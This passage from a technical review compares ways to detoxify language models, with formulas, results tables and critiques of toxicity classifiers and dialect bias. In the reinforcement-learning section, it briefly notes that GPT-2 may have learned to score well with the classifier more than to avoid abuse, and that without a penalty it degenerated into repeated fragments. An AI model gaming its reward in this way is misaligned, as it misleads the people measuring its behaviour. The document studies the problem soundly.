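where p(text | clean) is the probability that the guide gives to the text after the non-toxic label. Suppose that the text so far is "You are such an" and fits both labels equally well. The guide gives "idiot" a probability of 2% after the toxic label and 0.1% after the non-toxic one. It gives "angel" 0.5% and 1%. Then P(clean) is 0.1/2.1 = 5% for "idiot" and 1/1.5 = 67% for "angel". Two runs of the guide, one with each label, are enough to score every token in the vocabulary this way.

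GeDi then combines the two models much as DIRECTOR combines its two heads:

P(token) ∝ P_GPT-2(token) × P(clean | text with token)^ω

In the example, setting ω to 1 divides the odds of "idiot" against "angel" by 14. Detoxification used a much stronger setting, ω = 30.

The guide's training loss is a mix:

L = λ L_gen + (1 − λ) L_disc

L_gen is the language-modelling loss on text that follows the correct label. L_disc is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bayes' rule gives to the correct label. A higher λ here gives the discrimination loss less weight, the opposite of its effect in the joint loss described earlier. At λ = 1.0 there is no discrimination loss, and at λ = 0.6 it has 40% of the weight.

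This discrimination loss has no classification head. It depends on the guide's word probabilities, so it acts on them directly. For a toxic comment, let P be the probability that Bayes' rule gives to "toxic". The slope of L_disc is

−(1 − P) with respect to log p(text | toxic), and 1 − P with respect to log p(text | clean)

A training step therefore makes the comment more likely after the toxic label and less likely after the clean one. L_gen only makes it more likely after the toxic label. If a guide is trained with L_gen alone, only the clean examples make insults less likely after the clean label, and their effect is weak.

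### GeDi with and without the discrimination loss

Krause and colleagues tested the added loss by comparing guides trained at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.0. Their prompts were the openings of toxic comments, limited to those that a classifier was less sure were toxic. People rated 100 outputs from each system for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

| System | Toxicity (lower is better) | Linguistic quality (higher is better) |
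|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without a guide | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| Guide without the discrimination loss (λ = 1.0) | 1.13 | 3.25 |
| Guide with the discrimination loss (λ = 0.6) | 1.17 | 3.44 |

Both guides lowered toxicity, and the one without the discrimination loss did marginally better. The difference of 0.04 could easily be noise, because with 100 outputs each average has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05. The result does rule out a large benefit from the loss under these settings. The 0.19-point gain in quality is more promising but still borderline for a sample of this size.

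The two guides also differed in a bias and a threshold applied during generation, according to the appendix to *GeDi*. Either setting could have hidden or created a small benefit. In separate tests, the mixed loss made the guide better at classifying text and worse at predicting it, roughly as expected from moving weight between the two tasks.

A sentiment experiment by Krause and colleagues suggests where the loss does matter. They trained models on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then used each model both to guide GPT-2 XL and to generate text on its own. The prompts were 50 openings of book chapters, and people rated how positive the continuations were from 1 to 5.

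| System | Positive label | Negative label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide for GPT-2, λ = 1.0 | 3.85 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Guide for GPT-2, λ = 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| Writing directly, λ = 1.0 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Writing directly, λ = 0.6 | 3.36 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

The discrimination loss nearly doubled the effect of the label when the trained model wrote the text itself. When the model served as a guide, the label had a strong effect with or without the loss. This makes sense because steering by Bayes' rule already compares the two labels at every word and magnifies the difference. A model that writes directly uses only its own clean or positive predictions, so any contrast between the labels has to come from training.

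The loss did help the guide in a harder task with four news topics. According to a classifier, 74% of outputs matched the requested topic with the loss (λ = 0.8), compared with 61% without it (λ = 1.0). Telling toxic from clean comments may be easy enough for a guide to do without the loss.

### The same loss with no contrast while writing

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, tested almost exactly the missing case for toxicity. They froze a medium GPT-2 and trained two prefixes, one for toxic text and one for clean text. A prefix is a set of learned numbers that every layer of GPT-2 processes as if they came from extra tokens before the prompt, ten in this case. The training loss weighted language modelling at 0.8 and a discrimination loss of the same form as GeDi's at 0.2. They generated text with only the clean prefix,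 without a guide or any comparison with the toxic prefix.

The test used 203 prompts that the RealToxicityPrompts data set marks as challenging but that do not score as toxic, with 20 continuations per prompt. Toxicity, measured with the Perspective API, was 57.4% for plain GPT-2, 51.7% with a clean prefix trained on the language-modelling loss alone, and 21.7% with one trained on both losses. Removing the discrimination loss therefore eliminated 84% of the reduction in toxicity, compared with 18% to 31% in ADLM.

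The difference probably comes from how each system uses the toxic examples. ADLM still learns to predict toxic comments without its discriminator, and the suppression step uses those predictions to lower the probability of toxic words. When prefix training drops the discrimination loss, the toxic comments have no effect on the clean prefix, because the two prefixes train separately and GPT-2 is frozen. The clean prefix then learns only by imitating clean comments, which is a weak way to teach a model what to avoid. Qian and colleagues similarly argue that detoxification requires the model to avoid certain words in context, which ordinary prefix training cannot teach.

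The result is impressive for a loss that changes only about half a million parameters in the clean prefix. A general breakdown of the text seems to explain little of it, since perplexity rose from 37 to 79 without the discrimination loss and only to 85 with it.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. Prefixes trained on 24 examples per class gave 18.8% toxicity, those trained on 1,000 gave 31.1%, and those trained on the full data gave 21.7%. Adding data should not raise toxicity and then lower it, so results probably vary by several points between training runs, but that much variation could not explain a 30-point drop.

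### Replies to offensive comments

A later test of the same method in conversation did not show this benefit. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, trained prefixes for DialoGPT on ToxiChat, Baheti and colleagues' Reddit data set. They counted a reply as safe if it was inoffensive and did not support an offensive comment. The average toxicity score was 0.156 for plain DialoGPT, 0.158 for a prefix trained only on safe replies and 0.157 for one that also had the discrimination loss. After offensive comments, both prefixes slightly increased toxicity, with scores of 0.188, 0.208 and 0.215 in the same order.

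One possible reason is that DialoGPT's toxicity scores were already low, which left less room for improvement. Another is that the label covered two different faults. "I agree" is safe after a harmless remark and unsafe after an insult, and Qian and Yan argue that neither kind of prefix can learn such a rule from labels that only separate safe from unsafe. Both prefixes produced more support for offensive comments than plain DialoGPT did, with scores of about 0.32 compared with 0.25. A discrimination loss can teach only the distinction in its labels, and this one was hard to learn from about 1,000 examples.

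ADLM did far better on the same data set. When Kwak and colleagues applied it to DialoGPT, with α lowered to 1.5, the share of offensive replies to ToxiChat prompts fell from 64.2% to 6.8%, and the share with bad words fell from 46.8% to 1.2%. Much of this improvement may not come from the discriminator, because further training on clean text alone reduced offensive replies to 10.6%, and the dialogue results don't include a version of ADLM without the discriminator.

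The starting percentage is also surprisingly high. Baheti and colleagues found that 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies were offensive, less than half the starting percentage here, even though all their test threads ended with an offensive comment. The two experiments must have generated or scored replies differently, so the fall is more informative than either percentage.

ADLM also took a stance less often. Replies that disagreed with the conversation fell from 11.6% to 0.8%, and replies with no stance rose from 38.2% to 60.4%. If all the remaining replies agreed, agreement fell from about 50% to 39%. Kwak and colleagues treat the drop in disagreement as an improvement, but disagreeing with an insult is often the better reply.

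## What does the reduction cost in fluency and coverage?

In the published results, DIRECTOR appears to reduce text quality only a little and ADLM a lot, partly because the two teams measured different things. In polite conversation, DIRECTOR's replies overlapped with human replies about as much as the unmodified chatbot's did. ADLM's text had a perplexity of 160, compared with 59 for plain GPT-2, yet human raters found it more fluent than the text of two rival systems. Neither team tested harmless text about minorities or in minority dialects, where other detoxification methods do the most damage.

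### DIRECTOR's replies in polite conversation

To check that DIRECTOR could still hold an ordinary conversation, the researchers tested it on ConvAI2, a set of friendly chats between crowd workers. They scored each reply by F1, which measures how many words it shares with the reply a person gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the human reply, and R is the share of the human's words that appear in the model's reply. *DIRECTOR* gives these results:

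| System | F1, 400 million parameters | F1, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 0.159 | 0.156 |
| FUDGE | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| PACER | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| Reranker | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| DIRECTOR with frozen layers | 0.157 | – |
| DIRECTOR | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| DIRECTOR with label normalisation | 0.158 | – |

DIRECTOR's F1 fell from 0.159 to 0.156, a drop of less than 2%. Differences this small probably mean little, since the reranker had the lowest F1 on the smaller chatbot and the highest on the larger one. The researchers used these conversations to choose the settings for DIRECTOR and the competing methods, so the F1 figures may be slightly too high.

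F1 fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the steering by raising γ in generation. They settled on 5, which gave very safe replies without losing too much quality. The slight rise in the token head's perplexity comes from training, so it would remain with the steering switched off. They give no figure for this rise, but suggest that a larger model might avoid it.

F1 is a crude measure of quality. In the driving-test example, the human reply was "Well done, was it your first try?" The reply "Congratulations! How many attempts did you need?" shares no words with it and gets an F1 of 0. "Was it your first try, you idiot?" shares five of its seven words and gets 0.71.

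In the repetition test on GPT-2, DIRECTOR removed most of the repetition, a change any reader would notice, but F1 only went from 0.117 to 0.115. A steady F1 on polite chat is therefore weak evidence that quality has not dropped, and it is no evidence about other kinds of conversation.

The researchers measured safety on hostile messages but did not measure F1 on them. Their examples suggest that DIRECTOR tends to placate people. When a Wikipedia user swore and demanded an end to messages about edits they had never made, DIRECTOR apologised for hurting their feelings and did not mention the edits. The researchers accept that such replies can be generic or off-topic, but think they might be a good strategy. This is reasonable when a message is only an insult, but less so when it contains a real complaint. Human raters preferred DIRECTOR's replies to the unmodified chatbot's overall, but did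 not rate relevance separately.

### ADLM's perplexity

Kwak and colleagues measured fluency as the perplexity of the generated text under the largest GPT-2. They compared ADLM with GeDi and with DExperts, which steers GPT-2 using one extra model trained on clean text and another trained on toxic text.

| System | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity | Change from GPT-2 | Published change, on a subset |
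|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 59 | – | – |
| DExperts | 0.32 | 96 | +62% | +53% |
| GeDi | 0.17 | 201 | +240% | +1,000% |
| ADLM without the penalty | 0.08 | 192 | +224% | +199% |
| ADLM | 0.12 | 160 | +170% | +109% |

The last two columns differ because Kwak and colleagues calculated their percentages only on non-toxic continuations of toxic prompts. The percentages may not be comparable with one another, because ADLM avoided more than twice as many toxic continuations as DExperts did, so the subsets probably differ. Kwak and colleagues also describe the 109% as ADLM's increase over DExperts, but it is presumably the increase over GPT-2, since DExperts has its own entry of 53%. In the main results, ADLM's perplexity is 67% higher than that of DExperts.

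The penalty in the table is elastic weight consolidation, which limits how far the discrimination loss can move the projection block. The penalty for moving a parameter depends on its Fisher information, F. To estimate F, a program measures how steeply the log-probability of the training text changes with the parameter, then averages the squared slopes over many texts.

Suppose that one parameter has an F of 100, another has an F of 1, and both move by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are

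(0.1/2) × 100 × 0.1² = 0.05 and (0.1/2) × 1 × 0.1² = 0.0005

The penalty for changing the second parameter is therefore a hundredth as large. The published formula has a minus sign in front, which would reward changes instead of penalizing them. This is presumably a misprint, because a larger λ lowered perplexity.

The penalty reduced perplexity by 17%, from 192 to 160, but increased toxicity somewhat. It could not have brought perplexity back to 59, because it keeps the block close to a version already trained on online comments. It also has no direct effect on the suppression step, which raises perplexity further as α increases. Kwak and colleagues give no perplexity for ADLM without its discriminator, so the effect of the discrimination loss alone on perplexity is unknown.

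### Why a civil reply raises perplexity

Some increase in perplexity is unavoidable when a model answers abuse politely. The scoring model learned from web text, in which abuse tends to follow abuse, so it finds a civil continuation surprising. Suppose that a toxic prompt breaks off just before an insult, and that the scoring model gives the insult a probability of 40% and a civil word 0.5%. Choosing the civil word adds

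−log 0.005 − (−log 0.4) = 5.30 − 0.92 = 4.38

to the total loss. Over a 20-token continuation, the average loss rises by 0.22 and perplexity rises by about 25%, from 59 to 74, even if the sentence is perfectly good.

ADLM's increase is much larger than that. Raising perplexity from 59 to 160 takes an extra loss of about 1 per token, or 20 over the 20-token continuation. Each continuation would need four or five such polite turns, so civility alone probably doesn't explain the result.

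Averaging may explain some of ADLM's high perplexity. Kwak and colleagues describe their measure as the mean perplexity of the continuations, and a few very bad passages can raise a mean sharply. If nine continuations have a perplexity of 60 and a tenth has 1,060, the mean is 160. ADLM's text could therefore be mostly normal but sometimes garbled.

Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the increase in perplexity to incoherent text that ADLM generates when avoiding toxicity, though they add that a higher score does not necessarily mean lower quality. Given their prompt "A woman has been jailed for life for killing her husband", ADLM continued with "for a picture. He wanted to buy a bicycle and had to commit." Plain GPT-2 also produced nonsense after some prompts, including this one, so a few examples are not enough to judge how much worse ADLM is.

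ADLM's vocabulary was at least as varied as GPT-2's. The number of different words divided by the length of the text was 0.62 for ADLM, 0.59 for GPT-2 and 0.32 for GeDi. ADLM is therefore not just repeating a few safe phrases, but garbled text can also have a varied vocabulary.

The human study is more encouraging. Kwak and colleagues asked 45 people to rate ADLM, DExperts and GeDi continuations of 20 prompts on scales from 1 to 5. ADLM scored 3.60 for grammar and 3.39 for overall fluency, both significantly higher than the other two systems' scores. DExperts had much better perplexity than ADLM, so perplexity was a poor guide to these raters' preferences. The three systems did not differ significantly in coherence. ADLM scored 3.00 on that scale, which the survey defined as a similar topic but not fluent.

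The study covered only 60 texts, one per system for each prompt. Using 45 raters makes the score for each text more reliable, but a different 20 prompts might have produced a different ranking. Kwak and colleagues also left plain GPT-2 out of the study, so the ratings show that ADLM compares well with the other systems, but not how much fluency it lost.

A model can also avoid abuse by writing less. In *Detoxification for LLM*, a detoxified version of the largest GPT-2 gave shorter replies to toxic prompts, and some were empty. Neither abuse scores nor perplexity would reveal this problem, because an empty reply contains no abuse and no tokens to compute perplexity from.

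### Harmless text about minorities and in dialect

A detoxified model may write fluently but handle certain subjects or dialects worse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium by measuring perplexity on tweets in African-American English, on matching tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They compared GeDi with DAPT, which trains the model further on clean text, and PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it writes.

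| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English, toxic | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| White-aligned English, non-toxic | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| African-American English, non-toxic | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Mentions of minority identities, non-toxic | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

The damage is clearest on tweets that mention minorities, where PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3, compared with 2.1 for non-toxic White-aligned tweets. PPLM raised perplexity more on these harmless tweets than on the toxic ones. The proportional increase for African-American English was only slightly larger than for White-aligned English, but GPT-2's perplexity on the dialect was already much higher. Part of every increase probably comes from training on online comments and testing on tweets.

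As Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi's steering by raising ω, the perplexity of African-American English went from about three times that of White-aligned English to almost 400 times. For the table, they set ω to 0.3 because the usual value of 30 gave almost infinite perplexities.

Crowd workers also rated the detoxified models worse after African-American English prompts than after White-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic. They compared each model's continuations with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect, and preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often after the African-American English prompts.

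Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so these groups' names appear unusually often in toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the names as signs of abuse.

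ADLM may well have the same problem, because it was trained on the same collection of comments. Its suppression step would magnify even a slight association. If "gay" has a raw score 0.3 higher after the toxic label than after the non-toxic one, ADLM with α at 4 lowers the word's score by 1.2, which cuts its odds by 70%. Kwak and colleagues did not test for this.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar costs in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web pages. They used Perspective to filter the training data, and their strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. The resulting model had about the same loss on new pages as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be.

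Loss also rose more on text about women than on text about men, and more on African-American English than on White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best. Detoxification can therefore create a bias that the original model did not have.

Human ratings of the generated text for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency stayed within 4 percentage points of the unfiltered model's. This is consistent with the rise in loss, because raters see only the text a model writes and so can't tell which subjects it has stopped writing about.

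Loss can miss such an omission as well. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that checks finished texts and accepts those it considers toxic with a small probability ε. For a text of n tokens, the filter can raise the average loss by at most

−(log ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 18.4/100 = 0.18 per token, equivalent to a 20% rise in perplexity. A filter that wrongly treated every text about women as toxic would almost never let one through, yet perplexity on those texts would rise by at most 20%. A small rise is therefore not evidence that the model is fair, though a large one is good evidence of bias.

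### Errors in the toxicity scores

Classifier mistakes also affect the measured benefit. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text that Perspective had scored above 0.75. When the text came from strongly detoxified models, the raters considered most of it harmless. One false alarm, a description of a double bass course, had scored 0.95.

Words for minorities often triggered high toxicity scores. Among passages that Perspective scored as toxic, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. Lowering the score further might therefore remove mentions of gay people without removing much abuse. This is a particular concern for ADLM, whose toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts is already 4%.

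Perspective's scores have also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data, and the number of toxic prompts fell from about 22,000 to 12,000. When they rescored the same output from UDDIA, a detoxification method, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

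This matters for ADLM because its GPT-2 baseline exactly matches the figures that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. If Kwak and colleagues copied the baseline and scored ADLM with a later version, some of the apparent improvement comes from the change in Perspective. The discriminator's share would then be larger than calculated earlier. For example, if a newer version lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.51 to 0.40, the discriminator would account for

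(0.31 − 0.22) / (0.40 − 0.22) = 50%

of the reduction instead of 31%. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text at the same time, which avoids the problem.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they also warn about circular testing. They found that Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and misses implicit hate speech. If the training labels contain the same errors, a detoxified model can learn them and score better as a result. ADLM faces this risk because Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also supplied the labelled comments.

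Perspective is closing, so researchers need a replacement, but the obvious candidates have similar faults. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

Using a large language model as the judge does not remove the bias either. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of messages with the same meaning in standard and African-American English. Of the 19 models, 18 were on average more likely to call the African-American version toxic, and the mean gap was 9 percentage points. The test used only 20 pairs, and newer models have since come out. But the agreement among models from nine organisations suggests that switching to another judge won't reliably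 solve the problem.

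## Do other training methods make better use of the same labels?

Several other methods use toxicity labels at least as well as an auxiliary classification loss. Training GPT-2 further on comments labelled clean achieves about two-thirds of ADLM's reduction on non-toxic prompts. The CRINGE loss, which directly lowers the probability of words in toxic examples, matches DIRECTOR in a chatbot test and needs no classifier during generation. No published test appears to compare all the methods on the same GPT-2, so they can't be fully ranked.

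### Clean text and control tokens

The simplest use of the labels is to discard every toxic comment and fine-tune GPT-2 on the rest with the ordinary language-modelling loss. Another method keeps all the comments and trains the model with a control token, "toxic" or "non-toxic", in front of each one. The same model then generates text, always starting from the "non-toxic" token, whereas GeDi uses its guide model to steer a second model.

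Kwak and colleagues compared both methods with ADLM and three steering systems. They trained all of them on the same labelled comments and tested them on the same 10,000 prompts.

| Method | Extra work while writing | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Seconds per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | None | 0.48 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| Control tokens | A marker before the prompt | 0.26 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
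| GeDi | A guide model | 0.23 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| Clean-text training | None | 0.19 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | Repeated adjustments from a classifier | 0.17 | 0.49 | 206.6 |
| DExperts | Two extra models | 0.08 | 0.32 | 24.0 |
| ADLM | An extra layer, run twice | 0.04 | 0.12 | 5.5 |

Clean-text training did better than control tokens on both kinds of prompt. It also did better in conversation, where 10.6% of DialoGPT's replies were offensive, compared with 29.6% with control tokens. This is probably because a model trained with control tokens also learns to write toxic comments, and a single marker at the start has little influence once a hostile prompt follows it.

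Every method that beat clean-text training on non-toxic prompts uses more computation per word. ADLM uses the least of these, but its lead doesn't come only from its auxiliary loss. Even without the discriminator, its toxicity probability was 0.12, well below the 0.19 for clean-text training.

The comparison is not perfectly even. Kwak and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because it is slow. By the equal-chance formula given earlier, 0.17 over 10 draws corresponds to about 0.37 over 25, which would make PPLM worse than every other method in the table except plain GPT-2. The parameter counts for PPLM and GeDi suggest that both generated text with the medium GPT-2, while the others used the smallest.

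### Control tokens during pretraining

Control tokens can work better if they are in a model's training data from the start. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They scored each training passage with Perspective, then put an instruction such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the passages that scored 0.5 or more, and a non-toxic equivalent before 90% of those below 0.1.

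With the non-toxic instruction before each prompt, toxicity probability was on average 61% lower than for models trained without instructions. Replacing the toxic passages with clean ones instead reduced toxicity probability by 17%. Only about 4% of the passages were toxic by this measure, so the replacement changed little of the training data.

The benefit depended almost entirely on including the instruction when the models generated text. Without it, abuse fell by only about 7%, a reduction 54 percentage points smaller than with the instruction and less than filtering achieved. The models had learned to tell the two kinds of text apart, but without the instruction they still wrote nearly as much abuse as before. This is a problem for any developer whose users can write prompts that omit the instruction.

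### Lowering the probability of toxic words

Unlikelihood training uses the toxic examples more directly. If the model gives a token in a toxic example the probability p, the added loss for that token is

−log(1 − p)

The loss is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The program applies it only to toxic examples and trains on clean ones with the language-modelling loss.

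The slope of this loss with respect to the token's raw score is p. If a slur has a probability of 0.1%, the slope is only 0.001, the same as the language-modelling loss gives when a clean word appears in that context. Training on a labelled slur therefore lowers the slur's score no faster than training on a clean example would. The loss has much more effect after a hostile prompt, where a slur might have a probability of 30% and therefore a slope of 0.3.

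Ordinary words in toxic examples are also a problem. In "Nobody cares, you idiot", the model might give "you" a probability of 30% and "idiot" 0.1%, so the loss pushes "you" down 300 times as hard. Clean examples push "you" back up because they contain it often, but they rarely contain insults. Enough clean text should therefore offset the push on "you" while leaving most of the push on "idiot" in place.

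The CRINGE loss compares the toxic token with an alternative. The program draws the alternative from the tokens the model currently finds most likely, leaving out the toxic one. If their raw scores are s_toxic and s_alt, the loss is

log(1 + e^(s_toxic − s_alt))

The loss has a slope of p / (p + q) with respect to s_toxic, where p is the toxic token's probability and q is the alternative's. For a slur at 0.1% and an alternative at 10%, the slope is about 0.01, ten times that of unlikelihood training. Each step also raises the alternative's score by as much as it lowers the toxic token's. The method assumes that the alternative is acceptable, but this may be false after a hostile prompt, because the model's most likely tokens can then include several insults.

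*The CRINGE Loss* compares these methods with DIRECTOR on the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot chatbot. It uses the same scorer as the original DIRECTOR experiment and measures F1 on the same polite conversations.

| Method | Replies scored as safe | F1 | Classifier while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 59.4% | 0.159 | No |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 0.165 | No |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 0.165 | No |
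| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 0.164 | Yes |
| CRINGE, repeated rounds | 99.9% | 0.166 | No |

One round of CRINGE training did about as well as DIRECTOR, even though the chatbot it produces has no classification head. CRINGE, the two versions of DIRECTOR, and a model that evaluates each token separately with a sigmoid all scored between 94.4% and 95.2%, despite having quite different losses. This suggests that the labelled examples matter more than the exact form of the loss, though unlikelihood training is an exception.

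In the repeated version, the chatbot answers the training prompts, a classifier labels its answers, and the program adds them to the training data for another round. The same classifier also produces the safety scores, so the 99.9% is probably too high. But the method also did better in a separate check with Perspective.

The table has no row for training on the clean examples alone, so part of every gain may come from the clean text, as with DIRECTOR's.

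### Training with a classifier instead of steering with it

*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) more directly compares using a classifier in training with using it during text generation. The method freezes GPT-2 Large and trains about ten artificial tokens to put before each prompt. At each training position, a toxicity classifier scores GPT-2's most likely next tokens. One loss term makes the tokens with clean scores more likely, and an unlikelihood term makes the others less likely.

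They tested the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and reported the average toxicity score, which is not comparable with toxicity probability.

| Method on GPT-2 Large | Average toxicity score | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial tokens trained on clean text | 0.108 | 27.4 |
| Clean-text training of the whole model | 0.089 | 47.0 |
| DExperts | 0.086 | 49.7 |
| DisCup without the unlikelihood term | 0.066 | 39.8 |
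| DisCup | 0.064 | 39.8 |
| Classifier used during writing | 0.062 | 354.8 |

In the last row, a similar classifier reranks GPT-2's candidate tokens during generation. This lowered toxicity about as much as DisCup did, but the perplexity was nine times as high. DisCup takes 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for plain GPT-2 Large and 2.54 for DExperts. At least for this kind of classifier, using it in training can therefore provide most of the benefit of using it during generation.

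The unlikelihood term barely lowered the score here, from 0.066 to 0.064. The first term already raises the probability of the clean candidates, which lowers the probability of the rest because probabilities must add up to 1.

### Reinforcement learning with a classifier as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a continuation and a classifier scores it. Training then makes the tokens in continuations that score well more likely and those in continuations that score badly less likely. The classifier can be any program that returns a score. Because it can score a sentence as a whole, a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it need not count as abuse.

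Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tried a version of this on the smallest GPT-2 in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*. They mainly aimed to reduce "non-normative" text, which describes behaviour that breaks social norms, such as violence, crime or rudeness. For two of the three story collections, the classifier had been trained partly on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one.

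They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on each collection and then trained it with the classifier. By human judgement, the share of non-normative sentences fell by 61% for everyday stories, 27% for plot outlines and 31% for science fiction. The first two figures come from only about 50 test sentences each.

The results for toxic text are weaker. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 model only on toxic comments and another on an equal mix of toxic and clean comments, then trained both with a toxicity classifier.

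| GPT-2 fine-tuned on | Toxic by human judgement: before | After | Toxic by the classifier: before | After | Perplexity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments only | 57% | 31% | 59% | 28% | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| Toxic and clean comments | 33% | 29% | 38% | 25% | 50.5 | 60.1 |

For the mixed data, abusive text fell by 13 percentage points according to the classifier, but by only 4 according to people. With about 200 test sentences, a 4-point difference is within sampling noise. GPT-2 may have learned to get good scores from the classifier more than to avoid abuse, which is a risk with any method that trains against an imperfect measure.

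The published formula is also puzzling because it scales up the language-modelling loss when the classifier rejects a sentence. If that loss is computed on the rejected sentence's own words, scaling it up would train GPT-2 more strongly to produce that sentence. The formula makes sense only if the target words come from somewhere else, such as the original stories.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a more standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. GPT-2 writes a continuation of up to 20 tokens, and the classifier gives a positive reward if it is clean and a negative one if it is toxic. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2:

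reward = classifier score − β log(P_new / P_original)

P_new and P_original are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to the continuation. If P_new is 20 times P_original, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3.

The program also compares each reward with the reward for the text GPT-2 writes when it always picks its most likely token. If a random continuation gets a lower reward than this baseline, training makes all its tokens less likely. Training therefore strongly penalizes a slur that GPT-2 happens to write, even if its probability was only 0.1%. But GPT-2 would write that slur only about once in a thousand attempts in that context, so it needs many attempts to learn to avoid rare abuse. Faal and colleagues used at least 150,000 training episodes.

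They tested the result on 4,000 RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, with 20 continuations per prompt.

| Smallest GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.234 | 0.700 |
| DExperts | 0.216 | 0.668 |
| PPLM | 0.337 | 0.657 |
| Clean-text training | 0.139 | 0.454 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.040 |

This is the largest reduction reported for any of the training methods on GPT-2, and the finished model runs as fast as the original. But it isn't safe to conclude that PPO beats ADLM, because the two test set-ups clearly differ in important ways. DExperts cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 83% in the test by Kwak and colleagues but by only 8% here. PPO also had the advantage of training on other prompts from the same collection.

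The improvement carried over to prompts from another source. On Wikipedia sentence openings about women, toxicity probability was 0.52 for plain GPT-2, 0.30 after clean-text training and 0.02 after PPO. Perplexity stayed close to plain GPT-2's for prompts about gender and ethnicity but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion.

The penalty was essential. When Faal and colleagues removed it, GPT-2 began repeating word fragments or short phrases until it reached the length limit. Such text contains no abuse, so nothing in it would lower its score from the classifier.

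This system also uses auxiliary classification losses, but to train its classifier. Faal and colleagues trained the classifier to detect toxicity and, as extra tasks, to identify the type of toxicity and any mention of gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The extra tasks raised its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.89, mostly because it found more of the toxic comments. F1 here combines the share of toxic comments that the classifier found with the share of its toxic labels that were correct. Faal and colleagues did not train GPT-2 with the classifier that lacked the extra tasks, so the effect of those losses on the generated text is unknown.

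A reward can also depend on earlier messages in the conversation. *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser) combined two general toxicity classifiers with a third that reads those messages, so that it can catch replies that agree with an insult. With this reward, toxicity in a 90-million-parameter BlenderBot fell from 24% to 5%.

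### Learning from pairs of continuations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward classifier nor new text during training. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred continuation and a rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(β [log(P_new(clean) / P_original(clean)) − log(P_new(toxic) / P_original(toxic))])

The loss falls when the new model gives the clean continuation a higher probability, relative to the toxic one, than the original model did. Because the formula measures both changes against the original, widening an already wide gap lowers the loss only a little.

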